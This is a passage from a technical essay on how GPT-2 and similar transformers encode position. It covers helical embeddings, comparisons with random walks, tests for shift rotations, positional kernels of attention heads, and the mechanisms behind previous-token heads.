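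The most useful comparison is with a random walk, in which each vector equals the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the principal components of long walks with many more dimensions than steps. Along the k-th component, the walk follows a cosine with k half-cycles, and that component holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first three components hold 83%. The corresponding figure for GPT-2 small, about 90%, is not far above this, though it is often quoted as a sign of how simple the model's positional code is.

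GPT-2's table has more positions than dimensions, so it is outside the limit for which they proved the result. But a commenter on *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on random walks and PCA, reports that the first component tends to hold at least 61% of the variance whatever the number of steps and dimensions. Onatski and Wang (2021) warn economists in *Spurious Factor Analysis* that a few components can absorb nearly all the variation in wandering data that contain no common factors, and that the standard criteria for choosing the number of components then confirm the spurious factors.

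Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and plotted pairs of components against each other. The plots closely matched Lissajous curves, the loops traced by two cosines of different frequency. Ning and colleagues averaged GPT-2's internal states at each position and found a clear pattern in all 15 pairings of the first six components. They attribute this to the high dimensionality of the positional pattern, but a random walk would also give a clear pattern in every pairing.

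Trained tables have some structure that a random walk lacks. A rotation produces a sine and a cosine of the same frequency with equal variance, whereas a random walk produces only one cosine per frequency. ALBERT base v2's components come in matched pairs, and many of GPT-2 small's coordinates share a period of half the context but differ in phase, which also requires both a sine and a cosine. The pairs are evidence of translation invariance, but they don't show that the table uses only a few selected frequencies, because any similarity that depends on offset alone produces approximate pairs. The wide gaps between ALBERT's strongest frequencies are better evidence of such selection, because a smooth local similarity would be expected to fill the lowest frequencies in order.

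### Testing for a shift rotation

A direct test is to estimate U from some positions and use it to predict others. The best-fitting orthogonal matrix is U = A Bᵀ, where A D Bᵀ is the singular value decomposition of S = Σ p_(i+1) p_iᵀ, summed over the training positions. For a helix, subtracting the mean of the p_i and the mean of the p_(i+1) from their respective vectors first allows for the slide along the axis.

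The fit on the training positions matters little, because an orthogonal matrix in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, enough to fit most of what 500 embeddings contain. A sensible test would restrict U to a few principal components, calculated from the training positions alone, and measure how well it predicts the remaining positions.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a similar test of how GPT-J, an open language model, represents numbers. The experiment fitted a helix to the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13 and so on up to 93 into the same space. Each landed roughly where the helix predicted, with 93, for example, falling between 89 and 95. This is good evidence of a continuous curve, which is what the experiment was meant to test. The same method would be too easy a test of rotation, because a point on any smooth curve tends to fall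 between its neighbours. A test of U should hold out a whole stretch of positions, for example by fitting positions 100 to 599 and predicting 600 to 999.

One-step predictions are also too easy. If GPT-2 small's helix makes two turns over 1,024 positions, each step turns it by only 0.7 degrees. Predicting that p_(i+1) equals p_i is then wrong by only about 1.2% of the radius, so even a U that misses the rotation could score well. A harder test is to apply U k times and compare U^k p_i with p_(i+k). At k = 256, the helix has made half a turn, and predicting no change is wrong by the full diameter. Applying U k times also multiplies any error in the estimated angle by k. If the embeddings turn faster in one part of the context than in another, as on the two-speed circle, the predictions will drift away from the actual embeddings.

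The last requirement is to compare the embeddings with smooth random curves that have the same number of positions, dimensions and typical step size. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein describe a demanding comparison, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which each step shrinks the vector by a small fraction α and then adds a random vector. In many dimensions, the process settles at a nearly constant distance from the origin, 1/√(α(2 − α)) for random steps of unit length, and keeps wandering at that radius. Its expected dot products fall as (1 − α)^Δ. It therefore has smooth embeddings of almost constant length and an almost Toeplitz Gram matrix, even though the direction of each new step is random. If the model has learned a rotation, a rotation fitted to its embeddings should predict held-out positions much better than one fitted to this process.

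Climate scientists have used this kind of comparison on temperature records. *Monte Carlo SSA Detecting irregular oscillations in the presence of coloured noise* tested apparent cycles against random series with memory. It concluded that earlier work had considerably overestimated the evidence for cycles lasting years or decades in two historical records, though other oscillations passed the test. Farrell's post doesn't compare its curve with random ones or test predictions on held-out data, so the rotation it proposes remains a reasonable conjecture.

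### Why a helix and not a line?

A model that only had to distinguish 1,024 positions could place them along a straight line. Commenters discussing GPT-2's helix online suggested several reasons why training might not produce one. One was that a line is a helix with no curvature, so getting exactly that would be a coincidence. Another was that training may keep weights small, so a long curve would have to coil up to stay near the origin. Both reasons are plausible, but they don't explain why the coil would be regular.

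A better reason is that a head could do less with embeddings on a line than with a rotation. Such embeddings have a fixed part and a part proportional to position, so for any query-key matrix M the positional term has the form A + Bi + Cj + Dij. This depends only on i − j if D = 0 and C = −B, which leaves A + B(i − j). Like the cross terms, this sloping line cannot single out the token exactly one back. A rotation supplies cosines, which can peak at a chosen offset.

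A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street derives all the possible schemes that transform queries and keys linearly according to position. If the score depends only on the difference between positions, and varies continuously with it, the transformations must be built from rotations, exponential growth or decay, and polynomial terms. The post uses the simplest polynomial case, a line, to reconstruct ALiBi, which lowers the score in proportion to distance. Learned embeddings don't have to follow these rules, but the list is a useful guide to the patterns a model could learn.

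LayerNorm gives a reason to prefer rotations. If the position embeddings continued along a line, |p_i| would keep growing, and after LayerNorm's rescaling the token's share of the result would shrink towards the end of the context. Gibson argues that a model can avoid most of this entanglement of token and position by keeping |p_i| near a constant C, as GPT-2 roughly does past the early positions. The argument should also hold for any position-like quantity that a model computes, such as the number of the current sentence.

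Constant length puts the embeddings on a sphere but does not make them rotate, as the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process shows. For that, the distance between two embeddings must also depend only on their offset. Given both conditions,

p_i · p_j = C² − ½ |p_i − p_j|²

is a function of the offset alone, so the Gram matrix is Toeplitz and U exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) offers a reason for the second condition. The paper reports approximate translation invariance in GPT-2 and in small transformers trained on algorithmic problems, and conjectures that it arises when the training task is itself the same at every position. Grammar is much the same at position 200 as at position 800, so language modelling comes close, except at the beginning of a document.

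A single circle would be an awkward way to encode 1,024 positions. With one turn over the whole context, neighbours would be only 0.35 degrees apart. Two turns double the spacing but make positions 512 apart coincide, so another coordinate must separate them. A slow drift along an axis can do this, turning the circle into a helix, though the position vectors then vary modestly in length. This explanation fits GPT-2 well, but it came after the observation. Training the same small model with and without LayerNorm, and with different penalties on large weights, would test it.

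### Rotating embeddings and the heads that read them

A head's positional term is p_iᵀ M p_j, and a perfect rotation in the embeddings doesn't make that term depend on offset. Take a single plane, with p_i = (sin ωi, cos ωi), and a head whose M keeps the first coordinate and discards the second. The term is then

sin(ωi) sin(ωj) = ½ cos(ωΔ) − ½ cos(ω(i + j))

The second part depends on where the pair is in the text, although the Gram matrix is exactly Toeplitz. Horn, Shridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Translational Equivariance in Kernelizable Attention*, prove that this dependence on absolute position disappears if M is a rotation of this plane multiplied by a constant. Training has to find such an M for each head, separately from the table. Conversely, the Gram matrix of a helix is not Toeplitz, but a head has a positional term that depends on offset alone if it ignores the helix's axis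 and its M acts on the circular plane as a rotation multiplied by a constant.

Research on a neighbouring problem illustrates that a model can have a geometric structure without using it. To break lines at a fixed width, a language model must count the characters in the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count along curves in a few dimensions, which attention heads twist as part of the mechanism that produces a prediction. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned the same task. Early in training, deleting the subspace that encodes the count had no effect on the model, but the subspace gradually gained influence as the curve formed.

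*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested the effect of supplying the geometry directly. Inserting a cleaned-up helix of character counts, taken from a model fine-tuned on the task, was not enough to reproduce the benefit of fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, which trained a model to match an ideal helix, transplanting activations from a low-dimensional subspace or from later layers recovered much of the improvement. Unlike positional embeddings, character counts have to be computed from the text, but GPT-2's position table raises the same question of whether the model uses the geometry. Answering it requires examining the query-key matrices of GPT-2's heads or intervening on them.

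## How is the positional part of a head's scores separated from the content part?

Since each head reads the positional embeddings through its own query-key matrix M, the quantity to plot for a head is p_iᵀ M p_j, not p_i · p_j. Its mean along each diagonal gives that head its own offset curve:

g_M(Δ) = mean over i of p_iᵀ M p_(i−Δ)

These curves can differ even though the embeddings are the same. Suppose the embeddings move around a circle by an angle ω per token. If M is the identity, the curve is cos(ωΔ), which is highest at the token itself. If M is minus the identity, the curve is −cos(ωΔ), which is lowest there. If M is zero in the plane of the circle, the curve is flat.

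Adding the same amount to every key's score doesn't change the softmax output, so a part of p_iᵀ M p_j that depends only on the query's position i has no effect on attention. This part does increase the spread along the diagonals, which can make a head look less regular than it is. Subtracting each query's score at one reference offset, such as Δ = 0, from the rest of its row removes it.

In a running model, the scores also contain content. The methods below differ in how they take it out.

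### Replacing or removing the tokens

Wennberg and Henter replaced every token embedding in ALBERT with ē, the mean over the whole vocabulary. The score becomes

(ē + p_i)ᵀ M (ē + p_j) = ēᵀ M ē + p_iᵀ M ē + ēᵀ M p_j + p_iᵀ M p_j

The first two terms are the same for every key, so they don't affect the softmax. The remainder is the position-position term plus the content-position term for an average token. Since the score is linear in each token embedding, the result is also the average score for two tokens drawn independently from the vocabulary.

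In the first layer of ALBERT base, the resulting matrices were close to Toeplitz, and curves from five query positions nearly coincided. Some heads peaked at the previous or next token, others covered several tokens on either side, and some hardly depended on position.

Wennberg and Henter then removed ALBERT's position embeddings and added a smooth function of offset to each head's scores, starting from these curves and training further on each task. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 78.8% with no positional information, 81.6% with the functions and 83.8% with the original embeddings. On SST-2, a test of sentiment, the figures were 85.1%, 86.0% and 92.9%. The functions recovered over half of the lost accuracy on MNLI but little more than a tenth on SST-2. Because the model had learned to work with the embeddings that were removed, these results don't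 prove that the curves miss most of what position contributes.

The vocabulary mean is an imperfect stand-in for content. It gives a rare token as much weight as "the", though weighting by frequency would correct this. It also treats the query and key tokens as independent, but at Δ = 0 they are always the same token. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings, the average content score at Δ = 0 exceeds ēᵀ M ē by the trace of MΣ. This difference comes entirely from content and can be large for a head that matches identical tokens.

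Replacing each token with the mean vector ē would also exaggerate the effect of position. The mean of many different vectors is usually shorter than a typical one, so LayerNorm would divide the sum by too small a factor.

The same problem is worse when the model is run on positional embeddings alone. In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell ran the two-layer TransformerLens model on random tokens with positional embeddings only, token embeddings only, and both. The previous-token head had a sharper peak in the position-only run than in the full run. The token-only scores were nearly constant except at the special token that opens each text, so the tokens could not have lowered the peak if the two parts simply added.

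A position-only run can locate a head's preferred offset, but it overstates how strongly the head prefers it, probably because of LayerNorm. Suppose the token embedding t and the position embedding p are perpendicular and equally long. LayerNorm divides by a factor proportional to |p| when the input is p alone, and to √2 |p| when the input is t + p. The positional parts of the query and the key both shrink by √2, so the positional term in the full model is half what it was in the position-only run. If one offset's scaled positional score led another's by 4, the lead falls to 2, and the resulting ratio of attention weights falls from about 55 to about 7.

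### Averaging over real text

Another approach leaves the tokens in place and averages over many texts. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong split the residual vector at position i of text c into four parts:

x_(c,i) = μ + pos_i + ctx_c + resid_(c,i)

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions, pos_i is the mean over texts at position i minus μ, ctx_c is the mean over positions in text c minus μ, and resid_(c,i) is the remainder. Setting μ aside and treating ctx_c and resid_(c,i) together as content gives four terms like those in the first-layer expansion. This split can be made at every layer.

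In the GPT-2 heads that Song and Zhong examined, attention to neighbouring tokens came mostly from the position-position term. Attention to identical tokens, or to the tokens that an induction head copies, came from the content-content term. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position-position term was highest at Δ = 0 for over 80% of query positions. A preference for nearby positions is therefore common, but in these heads the position-position term does not specifically favour the previous token.

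The arithmetic is exact, but calling the mean at each position "positional" assumes that texts have similar content at position 5 and at position 500. Samples that all start at the beginning of a document would violate this assumption, because titles and opening phrases affect the early means. Song and Zhong's results are somewhat reassuring, since the means had a similar low-dimensional structure when they gave GPT-2 program code and when they gave BLOOM, another language model, random tokens.

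Averaging can also misclassify real positional information. A token's place in its sentence varies from text to text, so information about it mostly averages out of pos_i and ends up in the remainder, even if a head uses that information. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder is not negligible.

*Positional kernels of attention heads* applies a similar idea to a head's keys. Let k̄_j be the average key at position j and e_j the difference between this average and the key in a particular text. For a query q in a head whose keys have d dimensions, the positional kernel is

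K(j) = exp(q · k̄_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q · k̄_l / √d)

where the sum runs over all the positions that the query can attend to. This is the attention the head would give to each position if only the average keys mattered. The softmax also makes kernels comparable between queries, because it removes the arbitrary constant in the scores. Content then enters as a factor c_j = exp(q · e_j / √d), and the actual attention weight is

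K(j) c_j / Σ_l K(l) c_l

For example, suppose the kernel gives 0.2 to one token and 0.01 to another. To receive equal attention, the second token needs a content factor 20 times as large, which means a scaled content score about 3.0 higher.

Averaging the keys from about 500 samples of web text is enough for stable kernels. The model computes its keys after LayerNorm, so the averages already include LayerNorm's typical effect. The method does assume that the average content at each position is the same, as Song and Zhong's does. A kernel also depends on the query, including the query's token, though in GPT-2 small this dependence is weak. (Rotary models need a kernel that depends on the key's content as well.)

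### The kernels of GPT-2 small

The first-layer kernels of GPT-2 small fall into three groups. Heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 (layer 0, heads 3, 4 and 7) have local kernels, concentrated on roughly the last five tokens. Heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.10 have kernels that decay slowly. Heads 0.5 and 0.11 have kernels that are close to uniform over the context. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* finds that six heads share an exponential decay over about 50 tokens, and argues that together they build an unordered summary of the recent text.

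The kernels distinguish heads that otherwise seem to behave the same way. Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 are duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. The kernels of 0.1 and 0.10 give more weight to recent copies, while that of 0.5 weights copies almost equally at any distance.

The effective token count summarizes how widely a kernel spreads:

ETC = 1 / Σ_j K(j)²

A kernel that is uniform over m tokens has an ETC of exactly m. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an ETC of 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. In a long context, a kernel proportional to exp(−Δ/50) has an ETC of about 100. The calculation omits the first five or so positions and applies the softmax to the rest, because heads in later layers often put much of their attention at the start of the text.

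In GPT-2 small, local kernels with a low ETC are especially common in the third and fourth layers. The induction heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 have nearly uniform kernels, which makes sense for heads that search for a matching token wherever it occurs. ETC can't identify previous-token heads, because a kernel entirely at Δ = 1 and a kernel entirely at Δ = 4 both have an ETC of 1. ETC also grows with context length for near-uniform heads, so comparisons between models need equal context lengths.

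### LayerNorm and the query bias

For the first layer of GPT-2, it is possible to keep LayerNorm in the formula. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, fold its centring and gain into M and write the unscaled score as six terms:

(t_iᵀ M t_j + p_iᵀ M p_j + p_iᵀ M t_j + t_iᵀ M p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (bᵀ t_j + bᵀ p_j) / σ_j

Here σ_i is the factor by which LayerNorm divides t_i + p_i. The vector b comes from the constant that GPT-2 adds to every query and from LayerNorm's learned shift. The corresponding constant for keys adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it doesn't change the softmax's output.

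The term bᵀ p_j depends only on the key's position. In heads 0.1 and 0.7, which Kamoda and colleagues highlight, it rises almost steadily through the context. If it rises by a constant c per token, it contributes cj = ci − cΔ, where Δ = i − j. The ci part is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining −cΔ is a penalty proportional to distance, as in ALiBi. An offset curve based only on p_iᵀ M p_j would leave out this penalty.

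The position-position term oscillates along the context, but it also gives nearby tokens higher scores. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two positional terms for a query at position 500 and applied the softmax, attention concentrated on the nearest tokens and the oscillation almost disappeared. This happens because the softmax exponentiates the scores, so a token whose scaled score is 5 below the highest gets less than 1% as much attention. An oscillation that is easy to see in the Gram matrix can therefore have very little effect on where a head attends.

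On web text, head 0.7's actual attention largely matched this prediction, but head 0.1's did not. Head 0.1's content-content term is too strong for position alone to predict its attention well. For a sample of tokens, that term ranged from about −50 to over 100 and was highest when the two tokens were identical, while the position-position term varied by only about 40 over most of the context.

Kamoda and colleagues measured each term's importance by removing it from the scores and calculating how much the attention weights changed. The two cross terms mattered least. The term bᵀ t_j, which favours certain tokens regardless of the query, mattered more than expected. In head 0.7, it tended to be higher for rarer tokens (its rank correlation with token frequency was −0.68).

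Kamoda and colleagues also suspect that the last embedding in GPT-2's table is odd because it is undertrained. GPT-2 has no 1,025th token to predict from the last position, and the causal mask keeps earlier positions from using that embedding.

### Does the average attention pattern move with the query?

A test can also start from the attention weights, without first separating the scores. *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers* (Thornton, 2026) measures whether a head's average attention matrix, R, commutes with shifts. Let S_k be the matrix that moves every position forward by k, wrapping from the end to the beginning. S_k R equals R S_k for every k only if R is circulant, which means it is Toeplitz and its diagonals wrap around the edges.

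The commutator residual δ is the average size of S_k R − R S_k, relative to the sizes of S_k and R, divided by the same quantity for a random matrix. It is 0 for a circulant matrix and about 1 for a matrix no more regular than chance. Thornton averages attention over four texts and 64 positions, then averages the result with its transpose, because the spectral interpretation of δ requires a symmetric matrix. A head is positional if δ is below 0.5, content if above 0.9, and mixed in between. GPT-2 small has 7 positional, 13 mixed and 124 content heads, and GPT-2 Large has 11, 53 and 656.

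Thornton then fixed the attention of the seven positional heads to patterns that depend only on offset, apart from the causal mask's normalization. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 2.5%. Without head 0.4, which is close to the threshold, it rose by 0.3%. Forcing the same number of content heads to attend uniformly raised it by 89%. When Thornton instead fixed those content heads to their average patterns, perplexity fell very slightly. So the content of the particular text didn't matter for these heads either, at least on the six evaluation texts. A high δ shows that the average pattern does not shift with the query, and a head that always attends to the first token would also have a high δ.

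Comparing Thornton's first-layer results with the kernels shows how differently the two methods classify heads:

| Kernel type | First-layer heads | Heads with δ < 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Slowly decaying | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Near-uniform | 0.5, 0.11 | 0.5 |

Heads 0.1 and 0.5 count as positional even though both are duplicate-token heads. Every token matches itself, so a head that attends to identical tokens will tend to put weight at Δ = 0 in every text. This produces a constant main diagonal without any contribution from positional embeddings, which probably explains the two heads' low δ. Head 1.5 shows the opposite effect. According to *The self-hating attention head*, it attends purely by token identity, for example from "cat" to "dog", and suppresses attention to the token itself. Its average pattern should therefore dip at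 Δ = 0 because of content alone.

Most slowly decaying heads fail the test, but this may be an effect of the short window. Even when scores depend only on offset, the attention weights also depend on position, because the softmax divides attention among more tokens at later positions. For a kernel proportional to exp(−Δ/50), a token's weight on itself is 0.18 at position 5, where the softmax covers six tokens, and 0.03 at position 60, where it covers 61.

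Changing the texts and the window length also changed the number of positional heads in GPT-2 small, from seven to as few as three. Head 0.1 stayed well below the threshold throughout. The test helps find heads that a fixed pattern can replace, but it can't establish whether position or content produces that pattern.

### Do position and content add cleanly?

The methods that work on scores assume that a token's content and position contribute separately. In GPT-2, the embeddings largely support this. Gibson found low cosines, and Kamoda and colleagues report that the average absolute covariance between token and positional embeddings is 46 times smaller than the average variance of the token embeddings. The separation continues beyond the first layer. On web text, the overlap between Song and Zhong's position means and text means, measured by cosine similarity and averaged over the layers,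 was about 0.05 in GPT-2, 0.16 in BLOOM and 0.19 in Llama 2.

This near-orthogonality and the stable positional lengths that Gibson describes should limit LayerNorm's interference. The best direct evidence comes from *Positional kernels of attention heads*, which replaced the first-layer keys with approximations that treat content and position separately. This replacement typically changed the attention patterns by about 5% of their total weight.

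The cross terms are small only if M meets a further condition, because M can mix directions that are perpendicular in the embeddings. For example, if t = (1, 0), p = (0, 1) and M is a quarter turn, then pᵀ M t = 1 even though p · t = 0. Song and Zhong found that M in most GPT-2 heads is roughly a diagonal matrix plus a component confined to the main positional directions (about 20 of them) and some noise. The cross terms would vanish if the diagonal entries were all equal. The entries differ, so Song and Zhong offer this argument only as a heuristic, but it agrees with the small cross terms that Kamoda and colleagues measured.

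In later layers, the outputs of earlier heads may mix content and position, so a kernel summarizes a head's typical behaviour and is not an exact part of its score. Averages are still informative there because pos_i is a large component of GPT-2's residual vectors at most layers.

Attention to the first token is harder to classify as positional or content-based. In GPT-2, p_0 has an exceptionally high variance, which makes σ_0 large. Kamoda and colleagues explain that dividing the first token's negative score by this larger σ_0 brings it closer to zero and so raises the token's attention. In Farrell's two-layer model, the first token's high score comes from its token embedding. If training always puts the same token first, the split between its token embedding and p_0 is arbitrary, as it is for ALBERT's first position, so the share of this attention that counts as positional is also arbitrary.

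Song and Zhong omit the first token, and kernel calculations usually omit the first few positions. The resulting curve describes how a head divides its attention across the rest of the text. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token and nearly all the rest at Δ = 1 would have a kernel that looks like that of a previous-token head, so the share of attention that goes to the first token should be reported alongside the kernel.

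## How does a head attend a fixed number of tokens back?

Offset curves and kernels describe where a head attends, but not how its query-key matrix M produces that preference. Trained models provide evidence for two mechanisms behind previous-token heads. In one, M rotates the positional embeddings so that the score peaks at the chosen offset. In the other, the score increases towards newer tokens. The previous token then scores highest only because the causal mask removes later tokens and the head suppresses the current one.

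### Looking back by rotation

Suppose that the positional embeddings have a shift rotation U, so that U p_j = p_(j+1). Applying U k times then carries p_j to p_(j+k). For sinusoidal embeddings, *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) constructs the k-step matrix explicitly from two-dimensional rotations, one for each frequency. If a head's M acts as U^k on the positional embeddings, its positional score is

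p_iᵀ M p_j = p_iᵀ U^k p_j = p_i · p_(j+k) = g(Δ − k)

The head's offset curve is therefore the embeddings' own curve, moved k places along. Since g is highest at zero, the score is highest at Δ = k. The dot product is symmetric, so g(−1) = g(1), and the tokens on either side of the target get equal scores. (The formula doesn't settle whether the query or the key undergoes the rotation.)

Each head in GPT-2 small has 64-dimensional queries and keys, so the rank of M is at most 64 and it can rotate at most 32 planes. It doesn't have to treat these planes equally. If M multiplies plane m by a positive weight a_m as well as rotating it, the score becomes

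Σ a_m r_m² cos(ω_m (Δ − k))

Every cosine equals 1 at Δ = k, so the curve peaks there whatever the weights are. The weights affect how sharp the peak is and how high the curve rises elsewhere.

### Telling back from forward

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. In a single plane with p_i = (cos ωi, sin ωi), the k-step rotation splits into

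U^k = cos(kω) I + sin(kω) J

where I is the identity and J is a quarter turn. I is symmetric and J is antisymmetric. Since p_iᵀ p_j = cos(ωΔ) and p_iᵀ J p_j = sin(ωΔ), the score splits in the same way:

cos(ω(Δ − k)) = cos(kω) cos(ωΔ) + sin(kω) sin(ωΔ)

The first term has the same value at Δ and −Δ, so a head can't use it to distinguish the token k back from the token k ahead. The second term changes sign, which makes the distinction possible. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) states the general result that the scores between two positions are equal in both directions for every input exactly when the antisymmetric part of M is zero.

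The problem is most obvious in models that read text in both directions. *TENER* (2019), which adapts the transformer to finding names in text, points out that the dot product of two sinusoidal embeddings reflects their distance but not which comes first. To fix this, it uses a vector of sines and cosines of the offset in the score. The sines change sign when the key moves from one side of the query to the other.

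In a causal model, the mask can help with this. The symmetric matrix (U^k + U^(−k))/2 gives a score of ½[g(Δ − k) + g(Δ + k)]. If g is narrow, this score has one peak k tokens back and another k tokens ahead, and the mask removes the second. But this doesn't work for slow rotations when k = 1. In a single plane, the score is cos ω at the current token and cos²ω at the previous one. The previous token scores higher only if cos ω is negative, which requires a full turn in fewer than four tokens. With slower planes, the two peaks overlap and merge into one centred on the current token.

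The antisymmetric part can still be very small. It accounts for sin²(kω) of the squared size of U^k in each plane, which is 23% for ω = 0.5 and k = 1 but only 0.01% for ω = 0.01 and the same k. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) measures the balance between symmetric and antisymmetric structure in the query-key matrices of trained models. It also defines a separate directionality score, which is higher in models that generate text from left to right than in models like BERT. But scores for all of M combine content with position, so they could easily miss the small antisymmetric component that a one-token look-back depends on.

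### Why higher frequencies sharpen the peak

For ω = 0.5 and k = 1, the two parts add up as follows:

| Δ | Symmetric part | Antisymmetric part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The symmetric part alone peaks at the current token. Adding the antisymmetric part moves the peak to the previous token, Δ = 1, but the scores of the two tokens next to it are only 0.12 lower. The ratio of two softmax weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so giving the previous token ten times as much attention as each neighbour requires multiplying the curve by ln 10 / 0.122, or about 19.

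In general, the drop from the peak to either neighbour is 1 − cos ω, which is about ω²/2 for small ω. Halving the frequency therefore makes the required scale about four times larger:

| ω (radians per token) | Tokens per turn | Drop to each neighbour | Scale for tenfold odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.46 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.12 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 0.005 | 460 |
| 0.0123 | 512 | 0.00008 | 31,000 |

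The last row is a helix with two turns over 1,024 positions, like GPT-2 small's. It turns too slowly in its main circular plane for a head to single out the previous token by rotation at any plausible scale. GPT-2's positional embeddings also have some variance outside the helix. A head could amplify faster components there, but it would have to rely on a small part of the positional signal.

The drawback of high frequencies is that their peaks repeat. With ω = 0.5, the score at Δ = 14 is 0.98, higher than at either neighbour of the target. At a scale of 19, the token 14 back would get 64% as much attention as the previous token. Adding a second plane with ω = 0.05 and the same weight reduces that ratio to about 1% and barely changes the scores of the neighbours. A good look-back head therefore needs fast planes to separate adjacent tokens and slower ones to suppress the repeated peaks.

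### A lookup table instead of a rotation

A head can also store the relation between adjacent positions pair by pair. In the construction of Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, weight matrices act as associative memories, which are sums of products of paired vectors. For a previous-token head, the sum is

M = α Σ p_(j+1) p_jᵀ

If the embeddings have unit length and are nearly perpendicular, the score is about α when the query is one place after the key and about zero otherwise. Random vectors in many dimensions meet this condition.

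Bietti and colleagues trained small transformers on character sequences in which each trigger character was always followed by the same character within a sequence, but by different characters in different sequences. When the triggers were fixed, a two-layer model predicted the characters after them with over 99% accuracy after their first occurrence, compared with around 55% for a one-layer model. The two-layer model's first-layer head always attended to the previous token. They then used a simplified model whose positional embeddings stayed at their random starting values, so a head doesn't need the regular geometry of a helix to look back.

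If the embeddings are exactly perpendicular, the sum sends each p_j to α p_(j+1), so it is a shift rotation multiplied by α, and the lookup table and the rotation are the same matrix. A lookup table for 1,023 perpendicular pairs would need a rank of 1,023, far more than the 64 available to a GPT-2 head, but a rotation of embeddings confined to a few planes needs only two dimensions per plane.

### Two heads in a small model

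L0H3 (layer 0, head 3), the previous-token head in *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, behaves much as rotation predicts. When Farrell ran the model on positional embeddings alone, a query at position 8 gave its highest score to position 7. Positions 6 and 8 came next, with about equal scores, and the rest were much lower. This is the symmetry of g(Δ − 1) around Δ = 1. With tokens included, most of the attention went to positions 0 and 7, but positions 6 and 8 got about 0.07 each.

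The position-only run also rules out the possibility that the head gives the current token a low score only because the query and key tokens match. If that were the reason, removing the tokens would have moved the head's peak to position 8. The low score there must come from the positional embeddings. This doesn't show that M contains an exact power of U, since one pair of equal neighbours is a limited test of a whole curve.

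Another first-layer head in the same model attends most to the token two back. In the position-only run, its attention was about 0.59 at Δ = 2, 0.28 at Δ = 1 and 0.10 at Δ = 3, with very little anywhere else. The peak is at the offset expected from U², but the logarithms of the weights at Δ = 1 and Δ = 3 differ by about 1.0, whereas g(Δ − 2) would make them equal.

One explanation is that the rotation angle doesn't correspond to a whole number of tokens, since nothing in training requires it to. A parabola through the logarithms of the three weights peaks at about Δ = 1.8 and predicts a weight of only about 0.01 at the current token, consistent with the very small weight Farrell found there in other measurements. Another possibility is that the curve peaks at exactly Δ = 2 but the head also favors newer tokens, with the score falling by about 0.5 per token of distance. Three weights from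 one query can't distinguish these explanations. Repeating the measurement at many query positions would help, and so would separating the part of the score that depends only on the key's position.

Farrell found that the look-back-two head's peak was much broader when tokens were included, so the head produced something like a weighted average of the last five tokens. This is another reason not to describe it as simply copying the token two back.

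### The failure at position 0

In the position-only run, the previous-token head could not attend from position 1 back to position 0. The rotation account explains this. Position 0's embedding is an outlier in this model, so a rotation that carries p_1 to p_2 and p_2 to p_3 need not carry p_0 to p_1. The key at position 0 then doesn't match the query at position 1. When Farrell included the tokens, the average attention pattern looked normal again.

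Induction nevertheless failed at the start of the text. Farrell placed a pair of tokens, A B, early in a sequence and measured the probability of B after A appeared again. The average probability was 0.055 when the pair was at positions 1 and 2, but 0.0000072, over 7,000 times lower, when the first A was at position 0.

The cause may be something other than the missing look-back. The previous-token head could attend to position 0 but copy the wrong information from it, or the induction head could fail to use what the previous-token head copied. Farrell thinks the underlying reason is probably that training texts begin with a special token, so the model rarely or never has to use an ordinary token at position 0.

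### GPT-2 small and the averaged embeddings

Adam Yedidia, who described GPT-2's helix, also investigated GPT-2 small's previous-token heads in 2023 and found a different mechanism. Yedidia began investigating after finding that averaging the rows of the positional embedding table in groups of 5, 10 or 20 hardly changed GPT-2's output, even though every position in a group then had the same embedding. Performance started to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

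One test used a prompt with repeated requests to copy a quoted string. GPT-2 gave over 99% probability to "apple" as the first word of its answer when the last string was "apple orange", and over 99% to "orange" when it was "orange apple". This remained true with the averaged table, even though adjacent words could then have identical positional embeddings. Heads L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 still attended to the previous token.

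Yedidia attributed this to the causal mask. Each token can attend to one more token than the previous one, so if early heads attend roughly uniformly, their outputs change along the text. For example, suppose that one coordinate of the table equals the position number, and that averaging in groups of ten gives positions 100 to 109 the same value, 104.5. A uniform head outputs the mean of this coordinate over all visible positions. That mean still rises from 50.0 at position 100 to 54.5 at position 109, almost exactly as it would with the original table, so the first layer can restore the order that averaging removed.

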